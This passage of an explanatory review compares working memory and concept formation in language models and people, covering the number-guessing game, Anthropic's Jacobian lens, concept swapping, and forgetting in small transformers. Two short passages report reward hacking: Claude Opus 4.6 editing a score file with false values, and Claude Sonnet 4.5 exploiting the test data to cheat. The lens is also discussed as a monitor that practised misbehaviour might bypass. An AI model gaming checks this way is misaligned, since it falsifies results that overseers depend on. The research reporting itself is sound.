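Seven of the models never said yes to any number, so their total was 0. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a total of 0.64. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085 for the range 1 to 10. This was apparently a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

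GPT-4o's answers give another reason to doubt that it had chosen a number. Every trial began with the same words, so its activations should have been practically the same until the question arrived. If it had chosen 7, it should have said yes to 7 in every trial and no to every other number. Instead it said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. It seems to have judged how plausible each number was when asked about it.

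A second experiment is less convincing. GPT-4o was asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. In 86.5 per cent of games, its answers eventually ruled out every object on the researchers' list. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model at every step which object to use and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games, so most of the failures need another explanation.

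The researchers attribute the results to the transformer's architecture. However, a transformer computes activations for every word of the acknowledgement and can use them when it produces later words. Those activations could encode a 7 even though the text doesn't contain one. The number game shows that these models, all from 2024 and early 2025, did not commit to a number, but that could simply be because training did little to encourage it.

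### Learning what to store and what to use

Working memory also involves choosing what to store and which stored item to use. According to one account of the brain, loops between the frontal cortex and the basal ganglia act as gates for both. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether very small transformers would develop anything similar when trained on a task designed for people.

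At each step, the model sees a symbol, the name of one of two boxes, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. It has to say whether the symbol matches the one already in that box. If the instruction is to store it, the symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose the left box contains K and the right box contains T:

| Instruction | Symbol | Match? | Reason | Boxes afterwards (left, right) |
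|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store, left | R | No | The left box contains K | R, T |
| Ignore, right | K | No | The right box contains T | R, T |
| Ignore, right | T | Yes | The last step did not replace T | R, T |
| Ignore, left | T | No | T is in the other box | R, T |
| Ignore, left | K | No | R has replaced K | R, T |

The transformers learned to do this by using attention keys to control what entered memory and queries to control what they read out. Each symbol's key came to include its box and its instruction. In the relevant layer, symbols marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention and symbols marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. When the researchers replaced a stored symbol's key with the key it would have had under "ignore", the model stopped attending to that symbol. When they changed the query to match the other box, the model attended to the symbol in that box instead.

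Relational concepts need the same ability as keeping track of boxes. Someone who reads that Plato taught Aristotle has to store Plato as the teacher and Aristotle as the pupil. If they stored only the two names, they couldn't say who taught whom.

Whether the gates developed depended on the training task. In one version, each box had its own set of symbols, so a model could succeed by memorising which symbols belonged where, and it developed no gate for reading out. Soni and colleagues then tested the models with symbols in boxes where they had not appeared during training. Models that had learned the full task were right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77 and 89 per cent for models trained on two versions with separate symbols. Even on the full task, some models scored above 94 per cent without learning good gates, so a high score does not show how a model manages its memory.

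Adding a third box lowered accuracy to 95.4 per cent, although every symbol was still in the context window. Models that had first learned the two-box task learned the three-box task quickly. Soni and colleagues think that part of the limit on human working memory may likewise come from the difficulty of learning to manage several items, rather than from a lack of space. Their transformers had only four attention heads and were trained only on these tasks, so the result shows what a transformer can learn but doesn't establish how large language models work.

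### Finding unspoken concepts

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that large models hold concepts that appear in neither their input nor their output. They found these concepts, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

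The researchers first measured how a very small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over positions in 1,000 texts. They then applied the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for words:

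$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores, and norm rescales the activations. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model output.

The lens averages over texts to remove effects specific to one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and 0.5 in another. The same push raises the score for "web" by 0.4 in the first text and lowers it by 0.4 in the second. On average, the push raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 and leaves the score for "web" unchanged, so the lens links the direction with "spider".

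In roughly the first third of the network, the lens produced nothing readable. In the last few layers, it mostly showed the word the model was about to produce. In between, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, it often showed concepts the model was working with. For example, "spider" appeared while Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers.

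Claude could also keep a concept active while doing something else. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the middle layers as it copied. The model may have held on to the concept despite the distraction, or it may have looked back at the instruction, which was still in the context window, for every word.

Another experiment rules out that explanation. The researchers added the direction for "lightning" to Claude's activations while it read a message saying that someone might have implanted a thought and asking what it was. No text mentioned lightning, yet Claude later reported it. In most trials with other words, Claude also named the implanted concept. When the researchers disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that best relayed such directions between positions, the reporting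 rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent. A transformer can therefore carry a concept forward in a conversation without that concept appearing in the text. The architecture does not prevent a model from keeping a number this way, although Huang and colleagues' models failed to choose one and keep it.

### Swapping one concept for another

To find out whether Claude used these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another and left everything else in the activations alone:

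$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The two columns of $V$ are the directions for the two concepts, $c$ contains the amount of each in the activations $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps those two amounts. Suppose the direction for SPIDER is (1, 0, 0), the direction for ANT is (0, 1, 0), and $h$ is (3, 0, 5). Then $c$ is (3, 0), the swapped amounts are (0, 3), and $h'$ is (0, 3, 5). The third number, which could stand for anything else the model represents, stays the same.

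| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after | How often swaps of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | Spider to ant | 8 | 6 | 70% of two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
| Capital, language and continent of France | France to China | Paris, French, Europe | Beijing, Chinese, Asia | 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
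| Name the language of a Spanish passage, or a famous author who wrote in it | Spanish to French | Spanish, García Márquez | French, Victor Hugo | Nearly every trial |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish to French | Spanish text | Spanish text | Almost never |

The France swap is direct evidence about how flexibly a model uses a concept. The same change redirected several different inferences, so the model must have drawn them from one shared representation of the country rather than from a separate memorised answer for each question. But at normal strength such swaps worked in only 40 per cent of trials. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens finds the wrong directions for them.

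These directions accounted for a small part of what the model represented. Without using the lens, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept, such as CHINA in a two-step question. Typically, 10 to 15 per cent of its variation lay along a few lens directions. Swapping that part for another concept's changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and that fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the rest from influencing the lens directions later in the network.

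They also removed the ten most active lens directions at every position. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies and summarising. Sonnet could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and pick out the odd one out about as well as before. Much of the evidence for human-like structure comes from odd-one-out judgements, so a model could apparently match people on these judgements without the representations it needs for multi-step reasoning.

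The Spanish passage shows the same division within one concept. Claude needed to know that the text was Spanish to continue it, but the swap did not affect its writing, so it must also have had the information in another form. This limits the lens as a safety tool, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass these directions too. The lens can be informative in less automatic cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, "manipulation" appeared in the lens output as the model typed the false values.

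### How many concepts fit?

About 25 lens directions were active at a time, but several directions can belong to one idea, so the number of ideas may not be far above the three or four items people can hold. To separate ideas from words, the researchers had Claude read lists of 80 words. After each word, they checked which words from the list were among the lens's top 25.

When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present across the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few, including those it had not yet read. When the list switched from animals to colours, colours replaced animals after a single colour word.

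Claude therefore seems to represent the category as a whole instead of remembering each animal, much as people hold more in memory by chunking. The speed of the change also shows that what Claude represents keeps up with the text. The new category is what displaced the old one, because when more animals followed, individual animals stayed active long after Claude had read them.

Anthropic published three commentaries alongside the paper, as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the theory that inspired the paper. According to this theory, the brain has a global workspace that makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache agree that 25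 overstates the capacity and that the contents may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate items.

They also describe two tests that they proposed and Anthropic then ran. In one, the first word of a sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the lens directions made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent. In the other test, Claude read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and was asked either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for France from the earlier middle layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often. Holding a concept in mind apparently helped Claude avoid the obvious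 answer.

Dehaene and Naccache still see a large difference in how the contents persist. Loops between brain regions keep an item active even when nothing new arrives. A transformer processes each token in one direction, from the first layer to the last, and does nothing between tokens. Its successive layers can partly substitute for a loop, and so can the text it produces, because each new token becomes part of its input.

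### One workspace or many separate concepts?

Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could have minds, accept that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others are not. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. One mechanism might make a concept available for arithmetic while an unrelated mechanism makes another available for creative writing, and the lens would detect both concepts because both affect what the model says. Evidence that the concepts compete for space would count against separate mechanisms, but Butlin and colleagues think the lens may distort measurements of capacity.

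The distortion arises because each of the lens's directions corresponds to a token rather than a concept. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a direction, although they express one concept, while "sheepdog" may have none because the model's vocabulary splits it into pieces. Counting active directions can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of concepts.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, believes that models have a working memory for intermediate results. He expects many parts of a network to use the same concept. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it looks up the concept of basketball whether or not a question about sport follows. If many later computations may use that concept, it is efficient to represent it the same way for all of them.

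Nanda also considers a simpler explanation of the two-step results. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might activate a general direction for Frenchness. Adding a direction for capital cities could then give Paris without the model first identifying the country. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer only because the directions for France and Paris overlap. Anthropic's results count against this, since swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

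Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, with mixed results:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak effect |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
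| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda suggests that the experiments may have failed because of mistakes in the replication or because the model was weaker, and that the two-step questions may have been too easy. Still, the experiments that failed or gave ambiguous results include the ones that best show a model reasoning with an unspoken concept. The evidence for such reasoning is strong in Claude, but it is not yet clear how common it is in other models.

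Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the replication also found that one meaning "what does it mean" tended to appear when a sentence was ambiguous, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun. After the researchers pushed its activations away from this phrase and three similar ones, it was more likely to miss the joke and praise eggs as a healthy breakfast. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that models hold some useful concepts for which English has no single word.

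### Writing things down

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start again from the first layer with that result in its context window. People also write down intermediate results when they work through a problem on paper.

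Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the lens directions harmed Claude's answers to school mathematics problems much less when Claude wrote out its working. The text seems to have held the results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit with a magic trick. A model had to think of four numbers, say 3, 8, 5 and 1, and repeat them in the same order, making a list of eight. It then had to move some numbers, set one aside and remove others until only one was left. Each number appears twice in the original list, four places apart, and the trick is designed so that one copy of a number is set aside and the other is left at the end. The model passed if it gave the same number for both.

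| Model | Answering directly | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 32% |
| o4-mini | – | 36% |
| o3-mini | – | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 100% |

The last three always reason in writing. Their success does not show that they held four numbers from the start, because they could have made up the numbers at the end and worked through every step then. A model could also pass by answering 7 both times, and about two-thirds of o4-mini's correct answers involved a 7. Huang and colleagues call written reasoning a bypass rather than a real working memory. That is fair if the question is whether a model can hold something without writing it down. Where the intermediate results are matters less for using concepts, as long as the model can find them and work with them.

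Written notes differ from working memory in ways that can affect reasoning. Anything the model doesn't write down may be lost. Outdated notes stay in the context window, so the model must learn to ignore them, as Soni and colleagues' small transformers did. The notes can also mislead readers about how the model reached its answer, as when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done another way.

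Park proposed testing whether a model can track a changing situation without written notes. Claude's arithmetic is a small example, because 21 and 42 appeared only in its activations on the way to 49. But the arithmetic took just three steps, and the whole problem was in view throughout. Park's test would require a model to track the situation over a long stretch.

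## Does limited memory make concepts more abstract?

Wang and colleagues found that current models score close to the maximum on memory tests where people forget a good deal. According to an old argument in psychology, remembering so much could make it harder to form concepts. People forget the exact words of a sentence soon after hearing it and can hold only three or four items in mind, so to retain anything they have to reduce what they experience to general categories. Someone who has seen 500 sparrows can't recall each one but knows what sparrows are like. A system that could remember all 500 would not need to work out what they had in common.

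This argument combines the claim that memory limits help people to abstract with the claim that a learner without those limits would abstract less. The second claim could be false even if the first is true.

### From "less is more" to "starting small"

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults because they take in less at a time, an idea she called "less is more". *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* (Poletiek, Conway and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence, which came from deaf adults who had begun learning American Sign Language at different ages. Those who had signed from birth knew its grammar best, and late starters knew it worst. Newport suggested that a young child's working memory has room only for small pieces of a sign, so the child learns the pieces first and then how to combine them. Late learners take in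 whole sequences, which they learn quickly, but they are worse at building new combinations from the parts. However, children differ from adults in many ways besides memory, any of which might explain the result.

A neural network avoids that problem, because a researcher can change its memory and nothing else. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, used a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of what it has read. The network had to predict the next word in sentences from a small invented language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees" in sentences like this, it has to connect the verb with its subject, "boys", across the clause in between.

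The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. It succeeded when he first trained it on only simple sentences, then gradually raised the share of complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language when its memory started small. Elman erased the running summary after every three or four words, then after every four or five, and so on, until he stopped erasing it in the last phase.

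Elman's explanation was that a short memory acts as a filter. At first the network could use only short sentences and fragments, and from these it learned to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Those distinctions then helped it learn the long sentences. Without the filter, it had to learn from all the complications at once and reached only a partial solution.

Starting small can also go wrong, because a restricted view of the data can produce the wrong generalisation. Elman gives the example of a network learning "one or the other, but not both" from four cases. If it doesn't see the case with both until late in training, it learns plain "or" and can't correct itself afterwards.

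Later researchers had trouble repeating the main result. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained similar networks 240 times on variants of a similar language. Their networks learned the full language from the outset, and starting with simple sentences did not improve the results for any variant. Their settings differed from Elman's, including much larger starting weights, but Poletiek and colleagues report that Rohde and Plaut later used Elman's settings and still found no benefit from a limited memory. Rohde and Plaut think that such networks pick up simple regularities before complex ones even without restrictions.

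Experiments on people have had mixed results too. In one, adults who learned some signs while doing a distracting task later used them more flexibly than adults who learned without distraction. In another, reducing adults' capacity did not help them learn an artificial grammar. Poletiek and colleagues' own experiments varied the examples rather than memory. Gradually making the examples more complex helped people learn a grammar with clauses inside clauses, and it helped more than only making the examples longer. This is good evidence that well-ordered examples help, but a teacher could provide them to a learner with a memory of any size.

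### Transformers that forget

The success of transformers seems to count against "less is more", since they learn grammar very well with near-perfect access to everything in the context window. But they also learn from far more text than a child hears. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, made a fairer comparison by training small transformers, with and without forgetting, on 10 million words. A child hears roughly that many in the first two to five years. To make a model forget, they multiplied each attention weight by a retention value that depends on how far back the token is:

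$$B(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < E \\ 1 - \left(\dfrac{d - E + 1}{n - E}\right)^{1/(e\alpha)} & \text{if } E \le d < n \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in tokens, $n$ is the length of the window, $e$ is Euler's number, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply memory fades. $E$ is the size of a buffer in which nothing fades, like the brief store that lets people replay the last sound they heard. If $n$ is 266, $E$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 2, tokens up to nine places back keep their full weight. A token 10 places back keeps 64 per cent, one 25 places back keeps 40 per cent, and one 137 places back keeps 12 per cent.

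Without the buffer, forgetting made the models worse, and they began to misspell words, apparently because they lost the first part of a word before finishing it. Models with both forgetting and the buffer predicted text slightly better than models with perfect memory that had the same starting weights and saw the same text in the same order. They were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, by 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and 2.3 points after 100 million.

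Thamma and Heilbron expected the forgetful models, whose memory was more like a human's, to resemble people more closely in other ways too. People read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can use the probability a model gives each word to predict reading times. Although their memory had made them better at language, the forgetful models predicted reading times less accurately than the others did, for two different groups of readers and at both training sizes.

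The gain in grammar has two possible explanations. Forgetting might lead a model to form abstractions because it can't retain the exact words. Or it might just build in the useful fact that most grammatical connections are between nearby words. Only the first explanation would support the argument about concepts. Thamma and Heilbron consider the second simpler but acknowledge that their results can't rule out the first. They also expect the benefit to shrink with the huge training sets of commercial models, which contain enough text for a model to learn the pattern on its own.

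Other work gives the idea limited support. In *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), Bu, Yang and colleagues compared several kinds of forgetting in small transformers, including some that depend on the intervening words and not only on distance. None predicted reading times significantly better than an ordinary transformer. Some models whose memory limit changed during training did better on grammar, and Bu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mita, Yoshida and Oseki in which gradually relaxing a limit had the same effect. In *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (2026), a somewhat constrained recurrent network learned artificial languages better than transformers did. It also outperformed networks with a more powerful kind of memory, possibly because those were less stable in training. All these studies tested grammar or reading,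 so they provide little evidence about concepts such as BIRD.

### Analogy from stored examples

*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models abstract less than people. The study looked at how English turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The researchers invented 200 adjectives, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", that did not occur in the training data of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and checked which noun the model gave a higher probability.

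They compared its choices with those of two much simpler programs. One worked out rules from real words, and the other, based on exemplar theory, stored the words and chose by similarity to them. Each program had two versions, one that counted each word once and one that counted every time the word occurred in the training text.

For regular endings, all the programs matched GPT-J equally well. For "-ive" and "-ous", the program that reasoned by analogy and counted every occurrence of a word matched best. For example, 88 nouns formed from adjectives in "-lative" end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", so counting each word once favours "pepulativity" as the noun for the invented adjective "pepulative". But one of the closest neighbours of "pepulative" is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. Counting every occurrence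 therefore favours "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also favoured.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose. The table shows how often each program or model agreed with the majority:

| | Adjectives in "-ive" | Adjectives in "-ous" |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy, each word counted once | 76% | 64% |
| Analogy, every occurrence counted | 70% | 52% |
| Rules, each word counted once | 72% | 56% |
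| Rules, every occurrence counted | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-J | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 40% |

People seem to use analogy too, but they appear to draw on a mental dictionary with a single entry for each word, however often they have met it. The models didn't abstract away from individual occurrences in this way. The same difference showed up with rare words. People find a word like "precancellation" more familiar than its rarity would suggest because they recognise its parts, but GPT-J showed no such effect. Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, says in Neuroscience News' *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought* that this lack of abstraction probably helps to explain why models need so much more text than people do.

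The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about the models. Most of the volunteers were highly educated, and even the best program disagreed with them on more than a third of the "-ous" words. The study also didn't test why people have consolidated entries, so it can't show that forgetting produces them.

The term "stored examples" can also mislead, because GPT-J behaves as though it had kept a trace of every occurrence but may not be able to look any of them up. Training sums its examples in the weights, so a word that occurs 1,544 times will normally affect them more than one that occurs 26 times. The results show that GPT-J gives frequent words more influence than people do, but they don't show that it has unlimited memory.

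### Categories before individual words

If a learner with a good memory had no reason to abstract, a transformer should first memorise how individual words behave and only later, if ever, learn what they share. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested this with GPT-2, a small language model for which other researchers had saved hundreds of copies during training. They compared verbs of giving, such as "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but different words tend to follow, as in "sell to the public" and "walk to the airport".

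At each stage, Jian and Manning measured how much the model's predictions differed between verbs. The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. With another pair of classes, which included "speak with" and "spray with", both changes began at the same time. Learning about individual verbs didn't come first in either case, but it did in a program that only counted which words occurred with each verb, so the text doesn't automatically produce the order seen in the model.

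GPT-2 has no human-like forgetting, so a transformer can form at least some broad categories early without it. The very small transformer that Jones and McClelland trained on sentences about eight living things also learned broad categories before narrow ones. The GPT-2 result is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' findings, because verbs in the same class kept diverging until the end of training. A model can learn the category first and later add much detail about particular words.

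### Measuring compression against meaning

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hofmann and colleagues, namely that models compress their concepts more than people do. They treat a set of categories as a compromise. Large groups are economical, but they lump together things that differ. Their objective adds up the two costs:

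$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\,\sum_{e_i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2$$

$$I(X;C) = \sum_{c \in C} \frac{|C_c|}{|X|}\,\log_2 \frac{|X|}{|C_c|}$$

Here $|X|$ is the number of items and $|C_c|$ is the number in group $c$. The first term, $I(X;C)$, is complexity, the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. The second is distortion, the average squared distance between each item's position $e_i$ and the centre of its group, $\bar{e}_c$. The number $\beta$ sets how much distortion matters, and a lower total means a more efficient set of categories.

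Suppose a model places four birds along a line, with the robin at 1, the sparrow at 2, the penguin at 4 and the ostrich at 5. If all four form one group, the centre is 3 and the squared distances are 4, 1, 1 and 4, so the distortion is 10/4, or 2.5. The complexity is 0, because knowing the group doesn't narrow down which bird it is. Splitting the birds into two pairs gives a complexity of 1 bit, because knowing the pair halves the possibilities.

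| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and ostrich | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.025 |
| Robin and penguin; sparrow and ostrich | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.225 |
| Each bird on its own | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When $\beta$ is 1, pairing the similar birds is best. When $\beta$ is so small that distortion hardly matters, grouping all four together is best. Keeping every bird separate, as a learner with unlimited memory might, is the best of these options only when $\beta$ is large.

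Shani and colleagues applied this to 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They took the items' positions from more than 40 language models and sorted them with k-means, a standard method, into as many groups as people had used.

The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Size made little difference. BERT, an older model that learns by filling in missing words, has 340 million weights and scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

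The models did much worse on typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlation was also weaker in the layers that best separated the categories than in the input layer. But closeness to a category's name is a crude measure. Rankings of animals by speed and size derived from LLaMA3-70B's activations were similar to people's rankings, so a model may have graded knowledge of a category's members that this test doesn't detect.

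With $\beta$ set to 1, the models' groups scored lower on the combined objective than the human categories did at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased toward statistical efficiency, while people tolerate untidy categories because these help them reason flexibly.

The comparison favours the models, though. The psychologists recorded categories and ratings but not positions, so the distortion of a human category has to be calculated from positions in a model's activations. The models' groups come from k-means, which tries to minimise distortion among those same positions. People may group things for reasons the activations don't capture. A Christmas card designer might well put robins with penguins, which looks like the worst of the four groupings on the objective. The result shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's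 activations, but it is weaker evidence that people's own representations are less compressed. Efficiency doesn't seem to make models more capable either, as Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the objective and scores on a broad test of knowledge.

### What a network has to leave out

Models can give too much weight to individual occurrences of a word, as Hofmann and colleagues found, and still lose distinctions that people keep, as Shani and colleagues found. Abstraction can mean treating 1,544 occurrences of "manipulativeness" as one word, or ignoring the difference between a typical bird and an odd one, and a learner can do a lot of one and little of the other.

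A transformer can keep everything it is given only within its context window. OLMo-7B, one of the models that Shani and colleagues studied, has about 7 billion weights and was trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 350 tokens per weight, so it could not have stored all that text word for word. Limited capacity therefore forces a network to compress what it learns, much as forgetting is supposed to force people to.

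What a learner retains depends on what it is trying to do. Training a language model preserves whatever most reduces the error in predicting the next token, and a common word affects that error every time it occurs. Storing "manipulativeness" separately can therefore be worthwhile, whereas knowing that an ostrich is an unusual bird probably improves few predictions. A person meets far fewer examples and has to use them for much more than predicting words. For example, a child who has seen two ostriches might need to guess whether one will bite. Human forgetting is also selective, as Thamma and Heilbron point out. People retain some words and lose others almost at once, whereas forgetting in Thamma and Heilbron's models depended only on how far back a word was.

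If limited capacity drives a network to abstract, then a network with more weights, trained on the same text, should rely more on particular occurrences. GPT-4's answers matched people's even less than GPT-J's did, which would fit this prediction. But GPT-4's training data are not public, and Hofmann and colleagues had to prompt it to choose an answer instead of measuring probabilities. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same text and give each the invented adjectives.

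## Do concepts depend on needs, goals and emotions?

A network that predicts text has no needs of its own, unlike a child who has to guess whether an ostrich will bite. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think this difference matters more for concepts than how much a learner can store. People often confuse three claims: that we create some categories to serve our goals, that reward and emotion determine which experiences we generalise from, and that concepts get their meaning from the needs of a living body. The claims need different evidence, and a transformer has better substitutes for goals and rewards than for a body.

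### Categories made for a purpose

In the 1980s the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as things to save from a fire. That category includes children, pets, passports and photo albums, although they look nothing alike. Barsalou found that such categories have good and poor examples, just as the category BIRD does. For instance, a passport is a better example of something to save from a fire than a toaster is.

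A good example of a goal-based category serves the goal well, whether or not it resembles the other members. Among foods to eat on a diet, for instance, celery has about 15 calories per 100 grams, apples 50, plain yoghurt 60 and chicken breast 165. The average is about 73, so yoghurt is the closest to average, but celery is the closest to a dieter's ideal. A learner that only averaged its examples would wrongly pick yoghurt as the best example.

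A transformer doesn't own a house or need to lose weight, but a user can describe a fire or a diet in the context window, and that description can serve as the goal. To use it, the model has to rank the same things differently for different purposes. LLaMA3-70B's activations contain the information needed to rank animals by speed or by size. This is weaker evidence that a model could form a category for a goal nobody has written about, because the training data contain plenty of advice on fires and diets.

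Developers also reward models for completing tasks, and a model with a task may group things by whether they help with it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write a program that added up lists of numbers impossibly fast. After several failures, it sometimes noticed that the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, so a formula could give the total without adding them. "Lists I can total without adding" is a category that exists only because of the goal. Using the formula was also a way of cheating, since the program would give wrong answers for other lists. Goals do create categories, but a learner can get its goals from a user or from training.

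### Which experiences a learner keeps

People recognise scenes better if they expected a reward, and dopamine may mark some memories for replay during sleep. This kind of selection could change a person's concepts as well as their memories. Suppose a child meets ten dogs, nine of them friendly and one that bites. If the child remembers the bite but only three of the friendly meetings, one in four remembered dogs is a biter, rather than one in ten. If exemplar theory is right, the biter will then influence the child's judgement of the next dog more than its actual frequency warrants. This bias may be useful, because being bitten is much worse than avoiding a friendly dog.

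The evidence for this last step is indirect. The reward experiments measured memory for scenes and new words, not the categories people formed from them. People with developmental amnesia acquire fairly ordinary concepts while forgetting most events, so selecting among remembered events can't be the only way needs shape concepts. Animals also learn without a current motive, as the rats did when they learned where the salt was before they were short of it.

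Pretraining is also selective, but what it selects depends on how surprising each token is to the model. When a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the correction to that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. If the model gives "poisonous" a probability of 0.95 after "Death cap mushrooms are", $1-p$ is 0.05. If it gives the correct next digit of a stranger's phone number a probability of 0.1, $1-p$ is 0.9, so the correction is 18 times as large. The model has already learned the fact about mushrooms, but this rule would not have made it learn that fact any sooner than an equally surprising phone number.

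Reinforcement learning after pretraining is closer to what dopamine does. In a common version, the weights $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{answer})$$

Here $R$ is the reward for an answer, $b$ is the average reward, $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the average reward is 0.6, an answer that earns 0.9 becomes more likely and one that earns 0.2 less likely. So good and bad outcomes affect what a transformer learns. But developers choose these rewards and normally stop giving them when training ends. That limits later learning, but it doesn't show that the concepts a model acquired during training differ from people's.

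### A body to look after

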